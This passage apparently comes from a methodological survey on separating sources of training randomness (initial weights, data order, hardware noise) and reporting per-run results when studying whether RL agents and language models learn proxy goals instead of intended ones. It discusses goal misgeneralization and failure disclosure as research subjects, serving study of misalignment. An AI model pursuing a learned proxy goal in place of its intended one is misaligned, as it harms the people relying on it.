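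Researchers can remove this noise, but only for a given machine. Reveron-Fonseca trained his small agents on a laptop's main processor, and rerunning a seed reproduced the weights exactly. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) describes a program that gave identical results on every run on one computer, but produced a different learning curve on a second computer with a different graphics processor and software.

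To vary one source at a time, a researcher needs a separate random number generator for each. If the sources share a generator, changing one source also changes the others. For example, a network with an extra layer uses more random numbers for its initial weights, so the agent would also train on different levels.

### Training every combination

In a crossed design, the researcher trains one agent for every combination of two sources of randomness. Ten sets of initial weights and ten sequences of training levels, for example, give 100 agents. All the agents take the same test, and their preference scores fill a ten-by-ten grid. In the simplified maze, this would take about 67 GPU-hours.

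The scores then divide into parts, much as they did for seeds and test maps:

y(i, l, r) = μ + a(i) + b(l) + ab(i, l) + e(i, l, r).

Here y is the preference score of replicate *r* with initial weights *i* and level sequence *l*. Replicates are complete training runs with the same initial weights and level sequence. The term a(i) is the average effect of the initial weights, and b(l) is the average effect of the levels. The interaction, ab(i, l), is the effect specific to the combination, as when one starting network learns to seek the gem after one level sequence and the line after another. The last term, e, is the difference between replicates.

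The following numbers are invented. Each cell gives the preference for the gem, in per cent, of two agents trained with the same weights and levels.

| | Levels A | Levels B | Levels C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1 | 95, 85 | 65, 55 | 65, 55 | 70 |
| Weights 2 | 55, 45 | 55, 45 | 55, 45 | 50 |
| Weights 3 | 45, 35 | 45, 35 | 15, 5 | 30 |
| Average | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 |

The calculation starts with four mean squares, which measure how much each part of the table varies. The mean square for replicates is the average variance within a cell, which is 50. For the initial weights, the variance of the row averages, 400, is multiplied by the six runs in each row to give 2,400. For the levels, the variance of the column averages, 100, is multiplied by the six runs in each column to give 600. For the interaction, the researcher subtracts the row and column effects from each cell average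 and adds up the squares of what remains, which gives 600. Multiplying this by the two replicates and dividing by 4, the number of independent differences left, gives 300.

Each mean square also contains the variation below it, so the researcher subtracts that and divides by the number of runs behind each average.

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | (2,400 − 300) / 6 | 350 | 61% |
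| Level sequence | (600 − 300) / 6 | 50 | 9% |
| Interaction | (300 − 50) / 2 | 125 | 22% |
| Replicates | 50 | 50 | 9% |

In this invented recipe, the initial weights matter most. With one run per combination, the researcher could have measured only the sum of the last two rows, about 30%, without separating the interaction from differences between replicates. Separating them matters because if the 30% were all interaction, training again with the same weights and levels would give the same goal, whereas if it were all differences between replicates, even an exact repetition might produce another goal.

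Replicates that keep every seed the same differ only because of the hardware, while those with new seeds for action sampling also include the effect of that sampling. Not every combination needs a replicate. Repeating 20 of the 100 combinations would bring the total to 120 runs, or 80 GPU-hours in the simplified maze.

Three sets of initial weights are far too few for a real experiment. If the row effects are normally distributed, the data in the invented table are compatible with a variance for the initial weights anywhere from about 60 to 2,500, the largest possible for scores between 0 and 100. With ten sets, the true standard deviation would probably be between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate. Adding rows and columns to a small grid therefore helps more than adding replicates.

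### Changing one source at a time

A simpler experiment varies one source and fixes the rest. This overstates how much each source decides, because the measured variation includes that source's interactions with the sources held fixed. In the invented table, ignoring differences between replicates, changing only the weights would give a variance of 350 + 125 = 475, and changing only the levels would give 50 + 125 = 175. These add up to 650, but changing both gives 525, because the sum counts the interaction variance of 125 twice.

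An experiment on image generators shows a similar excess. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained networks many times and measured the spread in FID, a standard score for generated images. The standard deviation was 0.29 when only the initial weights changed, 0.22 when only the data order changed, and 0.34 when only the random noise added to the images during training changed. If the three sources acted separately, changing them all would give 0.50, but the measured value was 0.44. That value was estimated from 25 runs and has an uncertainty of about 14%, so the gap alone is weak evidence of interactions.

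The evidence is clearer for longer training. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compared image classifiers over thousands of runs. After 64 passes through the data, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.160 percentage points when all the random sources changed and 0.158 points when only the initial weights changed, so changing the initial weights alone produced about 97% of the full variance.

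In the same study, pairs of short runs that differed only by a slight change to one initial weight disagreed on 7.0% to 7.5% of their predictions. Any early difference, however small, seems to lead training to a different result, so it would be wrong to conclude that the initial weights decide nearly everything. Changing one source of randomness shows how much variation it can trigger. To find out how much that source decides, researchers have to keep it fixed, change the others, and see whether the outcomes stay alike.

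Dividing the variance one source at a time is also a problem, because the result depends on the order of the sources. *What causes the test error?* (2020) shows this for a mathematical model of prediction error, in which the training sample dominated the variance in one order and the initial weights in another. In the invented table, the initial weights explain 61% of the variance when counted before the levels and 83% when counted after, because the share of the later source includes the interaction. The crossed model avoids this by giving the interaction its own term.

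### Goals that are nearly yes or no

The model above suits scores spread along a scale. If nearly every agent always or never pursues the proxy, it is better to label each agent and model the probability P that a run with given weights and levels yields a proxy-seeker:

log(P / (1 − P)) = μ + a(i) + b(l) + ab(i, l).

This is a logistic mixed model. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must be between 0 and 1. The model assumes the effects on the right come from normal distributions, and it estimates each distribution's variance.

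Measuring effects in log odds avoids false interactions near 0% and 100%. Suppose that a recipe yields the proxy half the time, and that one set of weights and one level sequence each add 3 to the log odds. Either alone raises the probability from 50% to 95%, and both together raise it to 99.8%. The level sequence adds the same 3 to the log odds with or without that set of weights, but in percentage points it adds 45 with ordinary weights and less than 5 with that set, which looks like an interaction.

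The model also gives finite estimates for unanimous rows. If all ten agents from one set of weights pursue the proxy, a separate estimate for that row would be infinite. The model assumes that all rows are drawn from one distribution, which pulls the estimate toward the others. Each combination still needs replicates, because a single yes-or-no result isn't enough to separate the interaction from chance.

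*When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) uses a related statistical model to study whether language models disclose their own failures. It reports the resulting estimate only for experiments with at least eight runs.

A simpler check is to count how often two runs learn the same goal. If a recipe produces the proxy goal half the time, two unrelated runs will agree half the time. If runs that share their initial weights instead agree 80% of the time, the correlation between their goals is 0.6, so the initial weights explain about 60% of the variance.

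### Initial weights against data order

The largest crossed experiment among these studies is in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020), which trained the language model BERT further on four tasks. Only the last layer, with 2,048 of the model's roughly 340 million weights, started from random values. On three tasks, the experiment paired each of 25 sets of initial weights for that layer with each of 25 data orders. On the largest task it used 15 of each, for a total of 2,100 runs.

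Dodge and colleagues report the overall standard deviation of the scores and the average standard deviation that remained when they held one source fixed. Dividing the second by the first and squaring the result gives the share of variance that the fixed source leaves unexplained. The table shows the resulting shares. Those attributed to weights and order are, if anything, slightly too high, because an average of standard deviations understates the remaining variance.

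| Task | Initial weights | Data order | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing paraphrases | 10% | 6% | 84% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 9% | 6% | 86% |
| Judging grammar | 21% | 12% | 68% |
| Judging sentiment | 0% | 27% | 73% |

Dodge and colleagues conclude that the two sources contribute comparably, which holds on the three smaller tasks. But the sources' separate effects leave at least two-thirds of the variance unexplained. Each combination was run only once, so interaction between the sources can't be separated from leftover noise.

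The initial weights did seem to have some consistent effect. One set ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the fourth, which would be very unlikely if the rankings were unrelated. The statistical tests in the paper are less convincing. All eight are significant, but they compare the best and worst seeds, which Dodge and colleagues had chosen by looking at the same results. Multiplying each p-value by 300, the number of possible pairs among 25 seeds, is a crude correction that leaves only two of the eight significant.

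*Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023) suggests that data order alone can split runs into groups. Tartaglini and colleagues took networks that had already learned from captioned images and trained them to judge whether two objects in a picture were identical. They then tested the networks on three kinds of object that the new training had not included.

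Tartaglini and colleagues trained each version with five seeds. One design, trained on random squiggles, got nearly everything right on the new objects with most seeds, but one of the five runs did much worse on all three kinds of object. Another design, trained on handwritten characters, had two low runs out of five. The other six combinations of network and training set showed no such gap across all three kinds. The networks started from the same pretrained weights, so Tartaglini and colleagues say the only randomness was in how the program grouped the training pictures into batches. They infer that the order of examples decides whether a network finds the general rule.

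The evidence for that explanation is limited. They added a new classifier layer to each network, and if its weights were random, the initial weights also varied. In BERT, a layer like this was enough to affect the results. Their explanation also leaves out hardware noise. With five runs, the true share of low runs could be anywhere from about 1% to 72% for the squiggles and from 5% to 85% for the characters. Repeating one data order several times with a fixed classifier layer would show whether the same order keeps producing the same result.

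### Data draws against training seeds

In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey trained a 35-billion-parameter web agent to correct one mistake in each of three tasks, such as continuing to act after placing an order. For each task, they trained it with every combination of three independent batches of training data and eight training seeds. They then measured how often the trained agent took the corrective action on screenshots from new attempts. This outcome is neither a learned goal nor success at the whole task, which they measured separately.

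The table shows each source's share of the variance, calculated from their estimates.

| Corrective action | Average rate | Data draw | Training seed | Screenshot | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after placing the order | 0.79 | 16% | 8% | 23% | 53% |
| Fill in the right field | 0.72 | 21% | 9% | 35% | 35% |
| Click a search filter | 0.29 | 48% | 10% | 7% | 34% |

The data draw mattered most on the hardest task, where it accounted for 48% of the variance. Sahu and Pandey conclude that changing the training seed is never the main cause of variation, but their figure for the seed, at most 10%, covers only its average effect across all three batches. If a seed works well with one batch and badly with another, that difference goes into the remainder, along with hardware noise. A team that kept its data fixed and trained again could therefore see as much variation as the seed and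 the remainder together produce, which is 44% of the variance on the hardest task and 61% on the easiest.

Three data draws also give a very rough estimate. On the hardest task, the estimated standard deviation between draws was 0.26, but the true value could be as low as 0.14 or as high as 0.5, the maximum for a rate between 0 and 1. Both authors work at AI companies, and the test websites and training system are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily repeat the experiment.

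Sahu and Pandey also found that the draws have to be independent. When they subsampled one batch instead of collecting new ones, the standard deviation fell from 0.36 to 0.18. None of the 24 subsampled runs failed badly, compared with 3 of 10 runs with independent batches. In a maze experiment, reshuffling one list of levels could hide variation in the same way.

### Agents that generate their own data

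In the experiments on BERT and on images, the researcher could fix the training data completely. A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data by acting, so fixing the environment's seed fixes the levels available but not the agent's experience. Suppose two agents with different initial weights receive the same maze. One reaches the goal in 8 steps, while the other wanders for 60 and sees many more squares. They learn different things from that maze and act differently in the next one, so their experiences diverge further.

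Agents can also get different levels if the program uses the same random number generator for levels and for random events during an episode, because an agent with longer episodes uses more random numbers before the next level is generated.

Nagarajan and colleagues call this growth of small differences the cascading effect. To measure it, they started from their deterministic program and let one source of randomness vary at a time. For each source, they trained five agents on the Atari game Breakout for 20 million steps. The table gives the scores at the end of training.

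| Source that varied | Mean score | Standard deviation | Relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Choice of stored experiences | 132.8 | 8.9 | 7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12% |
| Exploratory moves | 126.9 | 21.4 | 17% |
| Random events in the game | 29.0 | 10.9 | 38% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 44% |

Rounding differences alone produced a spread of 12% between agents with identical initial weights and the same exploratory moves, although it took tens of thousands of steps for the rounding to change any of their actions. In the image generators, repeating a run with the same seed changed the final weights by 5% to 6% but hardly changed the score. Dufour and colleagues measured a spread of 0.05 for the repeated runs, against 0.44 for new seeds. Rounding may have affected the agents more because their actions determine their training data, but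 the two scores are not directly comparable.

The ranking of the sources in Breakout is much less certain. A standard deviation from five runs can easily be wrong by a factor of two. Nagarajan and colleagues found no significant difference between the initial weights and the exploratory moves. The choice of stored experiences produced the smallest spread at the end of training, but the largest absolute spread in agents' best scores. The agents with random game events played a harder version of the game, which lowered their average score and so inflated their relative spread.

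A different design suggests that the initial weights may decide very little. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained agents to control simulated bodies from images. They prepared ten combinations of initial weights and early random experience and started two runs from each, with all other randomness independent. The correlation between the paired runs' scores was close to zero on all five tasks, whereas the scores would have been similar if the starting point decided the outcome.

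These results are compatible with the large spread that initial weights produced in Breakout. Nagarajan and colleagues changed the weights and kept the other seeds fixed, so their result includes every later difference that the new weights caused. Bjorck and colleagues kept the weights and changed nearly everything else, which measures how much the weights determine by themselves. Ten pairs can't rule out a moderate correlation on any one task, but the same result on five tasks makes a strong effect unlikely.

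Both studies measured scores, and an agent's goal may depend more on its starting point than its score does. For example, a network whose initial filters respond mainly to green might learn to find the yellow line through the green channel whatever levels it sees. But a bias in the initial policy can also disappear during training. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a simplified mathematical model to predict that an agent's initial tendency to choose one route would determine which of two stable outcomes it reached. In neural networks trained from three initial tendencies, with 20 seeds per tendency at each width, the outcome depended on width instead. All 60 narrow networks reached one outcome and all 60 wide networks reached the other.

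### Fixing levels or experience

Researchers can still separate some of the sources in reinforcement learning, but each design has a cost.

| Design | What the runs share | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of levels | The levels and their order | Agents still have different experiences in each level |
| Replayed experience | Every training example, in order | The second agent often fails to learn the task |
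| Branching | All of training up to a checkpoint | It dates the decision but does not identify the early cause |

A fixed list of levels is the easiest to combine with a crossed design. The program gives every agent the same levels in the same order, however long each episode takes. The effect of the list then includes all its consequences, including the different experiences agents have within the levels, which is what a designer wants to know before changing the levels. Reveron-Fonseca's agents cycled through the same 64 training maps, and one seed controlled the order of the maps, the initial weights and the sampled moves. Giving each of these its own seed would turn his set-up into a crossed design.

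Replaying experience fixes the data as well. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in pairs. The active agent played the game, and the passive agent learned from the same batches of experience in the same order, without choosing any moves. Otherwise the two differed only in their initial weights, so the design seems ideal for isolating the effect of those weights. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) uses the same arrangement to study agents that learn a model of their environment.

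But the passive agents generally failed to learn from data that had been enough for the active ones. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different moves in more than 75% of situations, averaged over 57 Atari games. Even when Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the same learning targets as the active one, it failed on all but the easiest games. They attribute this mainly to moves that the active agent rarely tries, because the passive network estimates their value wrongly and can't correct its errors by trying them.

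A passive agent's preference score may therefore reflect lost skill instead of a goal. The method also fits some algorithms poorly, including PPO, which the maze agents learned with. PPO is designed for experience from the agent's own current policy, but replayed moves come from another agent.

### Branching to find when the goal is settled

Branching several copies from one partly trained agent can save compute and shows when the goal becomes fixed. If copies that branch at step *k* always end with the same goal, the goal was settled by then. Otherwise, later randomness still affected it.

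In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used this method on image classifiers. They trained two copies from step *k* with different data orders and random changes to the images, then measured the barrier between the copies' final weights, much as Juneja and colleagues did for BERT models. If the error rose by less than 2 percentage points, they counted the outcome as settled.

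Only the smallest network was settled from the start. Larger ones became stable early in training.

| Network | Share of training before the outcome was settled |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% |

Copies that branch later also have less time to move apart, which could make an outcome look settled when it isn't. Frankle and colleagues checked this on two of the networks by training the copies for the full number of steps from every branching point, and the results did not change.

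Agents could behave differently, because an early preference might fix the goal sooner by shaping the data the agent collects, or continued exploration might keep the goal open for longer. Results from Bjorck and colleagues hint at when skill is decided. On a simulated walking task, several agents made no progress in the first 500 of 1,000 episodes, and most of them never recovered. The starting point didn't predict success, so the failures must have become likely between the start and the middle of training.

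A natural measure is the correlation between the final goals of runs that branch from the same parent run at a given step. For branches at step 0, it shows how much the initial weights determine the goal. It reaches 1 once later randomness no longer affects the goal. If it were 0.1 for branches at the start, 0.2 for branches after a tenth of training and 0.9 for branches after a quarter, the goal would usually have been settled between the last two points, and the initial weights would have had little influence.

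Reproducing the rest of an agent's training requires copying more than its weights. The forks in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* also inherit the optimizer state, which includes running averages of past updates, and the states of the simulator and the random number generator, so an unchanged fork should match its parent apart from hardware noise. Changing one generator in each set of forks would then show which source of randomness matters after the fork. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* does this by restoring the full training state and changing only the randomness in the model's sampled answers, while keeping the data order fixed.

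An experiment like this is feasible in the simplified maze. A researcher could train ten parent agents and branch each one ten times at each of five points in training (0%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%). The 500 branches and ten parents would take as much compute as 350 full runs, or about 233 GPU-hours, which is roughly a third of what Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 1,012 agents needed.

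## How have deep reinforcement learning papers reported this variation?

Most papers have reported averages. The main papers on goal misgeneralization give either a rate pooled over many test episodes or a mean over ten or fewer trained agents. Readers usually can't work out from these numbers how many agents pursued the proxy. The main exception is the maze study by Ramanauskas and Şimşek, which plots one dot per agent.

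### Counting the runs

| Paper and experiment | Agents per recipe | Test data | Result in the paper | Results for each run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | No number given | No number given | Failure rates at each training mix | No |
| Langosco and colleagues, wall the agent can pass | No number given | 114 arrivals at the wall | All passed through | In effect, because all agreed |
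| Langosco and colleagues, yellow line | No number given | 102 episodes | 89% chose the gem | No |
| Shah and colleagues, CoinRun | 10 | 1,000 episodes per agent | Mean reward | No |
| Shah and colleagues, apples and shields | 8 kept out of 10 | 100 episodes per agent | Means with 95% intervals | No |
| Shah and colleagues, following a partner | 1 existing agent | 100 episodes per partner | Means with 95% intervals | Yes, for the only agent |
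| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, cheese in the corner | 8 | 256 levels, 512 steps in each | Means with one standard error | One agent's map |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, longer training with the dish | 3 | 256 levels, 512 steps in each | Means with one standard error | No |
| Ramanauskas and Şimşek, simplified maze | 100 to 512 | 1,000 episodes per pair of objects | One dot per agent | Yes |

Langosco and colleagues write that behaviour was consistent across multiple seeds, but they don't give the number of seeds in the text or the appendix. Each run took about 30 GPU-hours, so a hundred runs of one recipe would have taken about 3,000 GPU-hours. They do report 102 episodes for the colour test, 114 arrivals at the wall and 950 game images for a test of the network's value estimates, but none of these is a number of trained agents.

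Not knowing the number of agents matters most for the 89% figure. If all 102 episodes came from one agent, the standard error is about 3 points, but it applies only to that agent. If they came from ten agents whose episodes had an intraclass correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 18 independent episodes, and the standard error for the training recipe would be about 7 points. The wall test partly avoids this problem, because when every pooled episode ends the same way, every contributing agent must have behaved that way.

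The word "seed" can also mislead, because it doesn't always refer to a training run. Shah and colleagues evaluated the agent that follows a partner with 100 random seeds for each type of partner, but those seeds only varied the test. The resulting interval shows how precisely they measured that one agent. A second training run could have produced an agent that stopped following a bad partner.

In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns reward by chopping trees that grow back more slowly as fewer remain. They show a single run, picked at random, in which the agent chopped down nearly all the trees before it learned to leave some standing. They report seeing the same behavior with other seeds. Picking the run at random is better than picking the clearest one, but they don't report how many other runs there were.

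### Choosing runs before averaging them

Shah and colleagues averaged ten CoinRun agents. For each seed, they measured the mean reward periodically, over up to 500,000 updates, and kept the version with the highest reward, which was not necessarily the final one. The appendix does not specify which levels they used for these measurements. If the coin was always at the end of the level, a coin-seeker and an agent that just moves right would have scored about the same, and the selection would mainly have removed versions with poor skills. If some levels had the coin elsewhere, the selection would have favoured coin-seekers.

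In one control, they made the coin invisible, and the agents trained with the coin at the end of the level earned nearly the same average reward as before. If an agent that ignores the coin earns 5 points out of 10 by running into it accidentally, and a coin-seeking agent earns nearly 10, then one coin-seeker among the ten agents would raise the average with a visible coin by about half a point. The nearly identical averages therefore suggest that few, if any, of the agents sought the coin. But even if all ten ignored it, the 95% interval for the share of runs that do so would be 69% to 100%.

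For the game with apples and shields, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents at each episode length, discarded the best and the worst, and tested the remaining eight. Discarding the extremes keeps a run that failed to learn from distorting the average, but it can also remove the only agent with a different goal. If the ranking used the training reward and the goal had no effect on that reward, that agent would have had a 20% chance of being discarded. If the ranking used reward on the long test episodes, where the goal does affect the score, that agent would probably have been discarded.

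The averages also leave it unclear whether individual agents trained on short episodes had a goal partway between always wanting shields and wanting them only near monsters. The average over eight agents would look the same if four had one of these extreme goals and four had the other.

An error band might separate the two cases, depending on how the researchers computed it. Suppose four agents collect 10 shields each and four collect 2. Resampling the eight agents gives a 95% interval of roughly ±2.8 around the average of 6. Resampling all 800 episodes as if they were independent gives ±0.28, which makes the agents look almost identical. The appendix describes the intervals as bootstrapped but doesn't specify whether the researchers resampled agents or episodes.

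### What a mean with an error band hides

Consider two invented groups of eight agents, scored by how often each one goes for the cheese instead of the corner.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the eight agents (%) | 20, 20, 20, 20, 80, 80, 80, 80 | 4, 16, 32, 48, 52, 68, 84, 96 |
| Mean | 50 | 50 |
| Standard error | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Median | 50 | 50 |

Group A contains two kinds of agent, while the agents in Group B are spread along a scale. A graph of means with standard errors would look the same for both groups.

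A band can sometimes reveal more. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean *m* over *N* agents, the standard error can't exceed

√(m(1 − m) / (N − 1)),

and it reaches this limit only if every agent scores exactly 0 or 1. With eight agents and a mean of 0.5, the limit is 0.19. A band of ±0.19 would therefore prove that four agents always went for the cheese and four never did, while a band of almost zero would prove that the agents were alike. The bands in between, such as the ±0.11 of Groups A and B, fit many different populations.

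A band of one standard error is also easy to mistake for the spread between agents. With eight agents, the standard deviation is 2.8 times the standard error. The standard error describes uncertainty about the recipe's average and shrinks as researchers add runs. Someone about to train one more agent needs to know the spread, which does not shrink with more runs. The band also often misses the true mean when there are few runs. If the scores are normally distributed, it contains the true mean 65% of the time with eight runs and 58% of the time with three.

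### Curves against the training mix

These problems matter most for graphs of how much training on distinguishing levels it takes to prevent a proxy goal. The 2% result in CoinRun comes from such a graph. So do the thresholds for ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, which are about 10% in the corner maze and 1% in the dish maze. For those mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested shares of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

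A curve like this can rise because more agents switch to the intended goal, or because every agent gradually shifts toward it. The invented example below uses eight agents at each mix. A cheese-seeker earns a return of 0.9 and a corner-seeker earns 0. If all the agents shift together, their returns have a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Levels with the cheese elsewhere | Mean return | Cheese-seekers, if agents switch | Band, if agents switch | Band, if all shift together |
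|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.22 | 2 of 8 | ±0.15 | ±0.02 |
| 3% | 0.45 | 4 of 8 | ±0.17 | ±0.02 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 8 of 8 | 0 | ±0.02 |

If agents switch, a team limited to the 3% mix could still find a cheese-seeker by training several agents, but if all the agents shift together, the team needs a better mix. The width of the band in the middle of the curve helps distinguish these cases, though real agents could do some of both.

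Langosco and colleagues do not report how many agents they trained at each mix, which further weakens the 2% result in CoinRun. Suppose that 30% of runs still learned to move right at 2%. If they had trained one agent at that mix, there would be a 70% chance that it did not learn to move right. If they had trained three, there would be a 34% chance that none of them did. Langosco and colleagues claim that goal generalization was "greatly improved". Abdel Sadek and colleagues later describe the same result as showing that 2% "prevents" goal misgeneralization, which is a stronger claim than an experiment without run counts can support.

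Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported averages over three runs when they tested longer training in the dish maze. Ordinary training had failed after 200 million steps when only 0.1% of levels separated the cheese from the dish. They continued to 1.5 billion steps, testing every 100 million, and found that the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. But the average would also climb in stages if the three agents had switched abruptly after 300, 500 and 700 million steps. Plotting the three curves separately would show whether each agent learned suddenly or gradually.

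This experiment also shows that the 1% threshold depends on the length of training. That fits their theorem, in which longer training should reduce the tolerance for error and so let rarer distinguishing levels matter. At even smaller shares of these levels, the extra training brought diminishing returns. Threshold curves from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the training lengths and run counts are similar.

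Abdel Sadek and colleagues also plotted the average proxy return, which moved in the opposite direction to the average true return, so a general loss of skill is not the main explanation. But separate averages don't show how each agent's two scores relate. If both average 0.45, four agents may seek only the cheese and four only the corner, or all eight may pursue both. A scatter plot of true return against proxy return, with one dot per agent, would distinguish these cases.

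Training 100 agents at a single mix in the corner maze would have taken only about 6% of the computing time the main experiments used, so limited computing time doesn't fully explain the small number of runs.

### Advice designed for returns

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) drew attention to how strongly reported performance depends on random seeds and implementation choices. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan et al., 2020) proposed measures of the variation between runs, including an average of only the worst runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommended interval estimates, the interquartile mean and performance profiles for studies with few runs.

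This advice is about return, and a better summary of training return can't reveal a proxy goal that earns the same return as the intended goal. The methods become useful for studying goals when researchers apply them to preference scores on levels that distinguish the two goals, though some work better for this than others.

Dropping the top and bottom quarters of the runs, as the interquartile mean does, makes sense for returns, because one exceptionally lucky or unlucky run can distort the mean of a small sample, while the median ignores most of the data. For goals, the exceptional runs may be the ones that matter. If a share θ of agents always takes the proxy and the others never do, the interquartile mean of their proxy scores is

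- 0 if θ is 25% or less,
- 2(θ − 0.25) if θ is between 25% and 75%,
- 1 if θ is 75% or more.

The statistic understates how common a minority goal is and overstates how common a majority goal is. A true share of 30% becomes 10%, 40% becomes 30%, and 60% becomes 70%.

Pooling runs across several tasks can hide more failures. With 18 tasks and ten runs per task, an interquartile mean over all 180 runs drops the lowest 45, so all 40 runs on four of the tasks could fail completely and be left out of the average.

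Hussing and colleagues, who studied consistency between runs, used the interquartile mean for their main results. They switched to the ordinary mean when they compared their method with agents that always act with a fixed, high degree of randomness, because this setting produced more runs with low returns and the mean is more sensitive to them.

A performance profile keeps more of the information by giving, for each threshold τ, the fraction of runs that score above τ. The profiles of Groups A and B differ clearly, although the groups have the same mean, median, standard error and interquartile mean (50).

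| Threshold | Group A above it | Group B above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 30% | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 50% | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| 70% | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| 90% | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Group A's profile stays at one half for thresholds from 20% to 80%, which means half of its agents are cheese-seekers. Group B's profile falls steadily, so its share of cheese-seekers depends on the threshold. With eight agents the profile is coarse, and a stretch that looks flat could be due to chance, so the tests for clusters need many more runs. For a single task, a plot of the individual scores contains the same information and is easier to read.

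### Training runs to behave alike

Hussing and colleagues treat variation between runs as something to reduce during training. They define the behavioural consistency of an algorithm as

V = average over pairs of runs *i*, *j* and states *s* of D(πᵢ(·|s), πⱼ(·|s)),

where πᵢ(·|s) is run *i*'s distribution over actions in state *s* and D measures how much two distributions differ. The states are those that the trained agents visit. Lower values mean that the runs behave more alike. Since agents that ignore their surroundings and always act the same way would score a perfect 0, the aim is to lower V while keeping the return high.

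Their method builds on algorithms that reward an agent for keeping its actions somewhat random. In the simplest case, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the agent's estimate of the future reward after that action and α is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the actions more random.

Suppose one run estimates the values of going left and right at 1 and 0, and another estimates them at 0 and 1. At a temperature of 0.1, each run almost always takes the action it estimates to be better, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their action probabilities, a standard measure of difference, is about 10. At a temperature of 2, the first run goes left 62% of the time and the second 38%, and the divergence falls to 0.12.

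Hussing and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the temperature is at least the largest disagreement between two runs' value estimates divided by a constant κ, the divergence between their policies is at most 2κ. They write the logarithm of the ratio between the two runs' probabilities as a difference in estimated values plus a difference in the factors that make the probabilities sum to 1, and each part is at most κ after dividing by the temperature.

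A single run has no access to the estimates another run would produce, so the practical method trains two value networks, called critics, within the same run and raises the temperature wherever their estimates differ. As the estimates converge, the temperature falls and the agent's actions become less random. Keeping the temperature high throughout works less well, because the agent tries actions for which it has little data and can learn from badly wrong estimates. At the lowest divergence that Hussing and colleagues measured, a fixed temperature gave a mean return about 7% below that of the adaptive method.

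The method was tested with ten seeds on each control task. In three ordinary runs, a running robot started once with a small hop, once with a walk, and once with a medium hop followed by a larger jump. With the new method, all three runs started with a wide jump. The settings that enforced consistency most strictly reduced performance by about 5% with one base algorithm and by more than 10% with the other. The variance of returns fell with only one of the two algorithms.

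The definition of consistency would need to change before it could measure goals. In training mazes with the cheese in the corner, a cheese-seeker and a corner-seeker can take the same actions in every state they visit. V would then be 0, even though the agents would act differently if the cheese were elsewhere. Researchers could fix this by averaging over states from levels that distinguish the two goals.

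The training method has the same limitation. Both critics learn from the same mazes, so they can both assign high value to moving toward the corner even if neither has learned to value the cheese. Agreement between critics may also be a poor guide to what the agent pursues. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave the highest value to positions just before the end wall, but the agent kept moving right when it could pass through the wall. Their algorithm trains the policy as a separate output instead of deriving it from the critic's estimates, so the mismatch may be smaller in the algorithms that Hussing and colleagues used.

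### What a paper should report

Most of the missing information requires no extra training, because the researchers already have a score for each agent. A paper on learned goals should report:

- how many agents the researchers trained with each recipe, how many they discarded and why, and how they chose which saved version of each agent to test
- whether each sample size counts agents, levels, episodes or images
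- the preference score and capability score of every agent, as a plot with one dot per agent or as a data file
- the same individual scores at every training mix, if the paper varies the share of distinguishing levels
- the number of agents that pursued each goal, the cut-off used to classify them, and an interval for the proxy share that treats the agent as the unit
- whether error bands show standard errors, standard deviations or confidence intervals, and whether a bootstrap resampled agents or episodes

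## Do language models trained by one recipe also differ in what they pursue?

Copies of a language model trained by one recipe can differ in skill and in which of two rules they learn. It is much less clear whether they also differ in their goals, because few researchers have trained many copies and even fewer have measured anything like a goal. Differences between runs can arise both in pretraining, when the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and in fine-tuning, when developers train it further on a smaller set of examples or with a reward.

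Copies differ in skill if one gets more answers right than another. They have learned different rules if they do equally well on ordinary examples but give different answers where the rules disagree, like the models that learned to turn statements into questions. To show that copies have different goals, researchers would need them to act over several steps and capably bring about different outcomes. Most studies have measured dispositions, such as how readily a model helps with harmful requests, which are weaker than goals.

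### One hundred copies of BERT

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) produced the 100 copies of BERT whose weights Juneja and colleagues later grouped into two clusters. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights.

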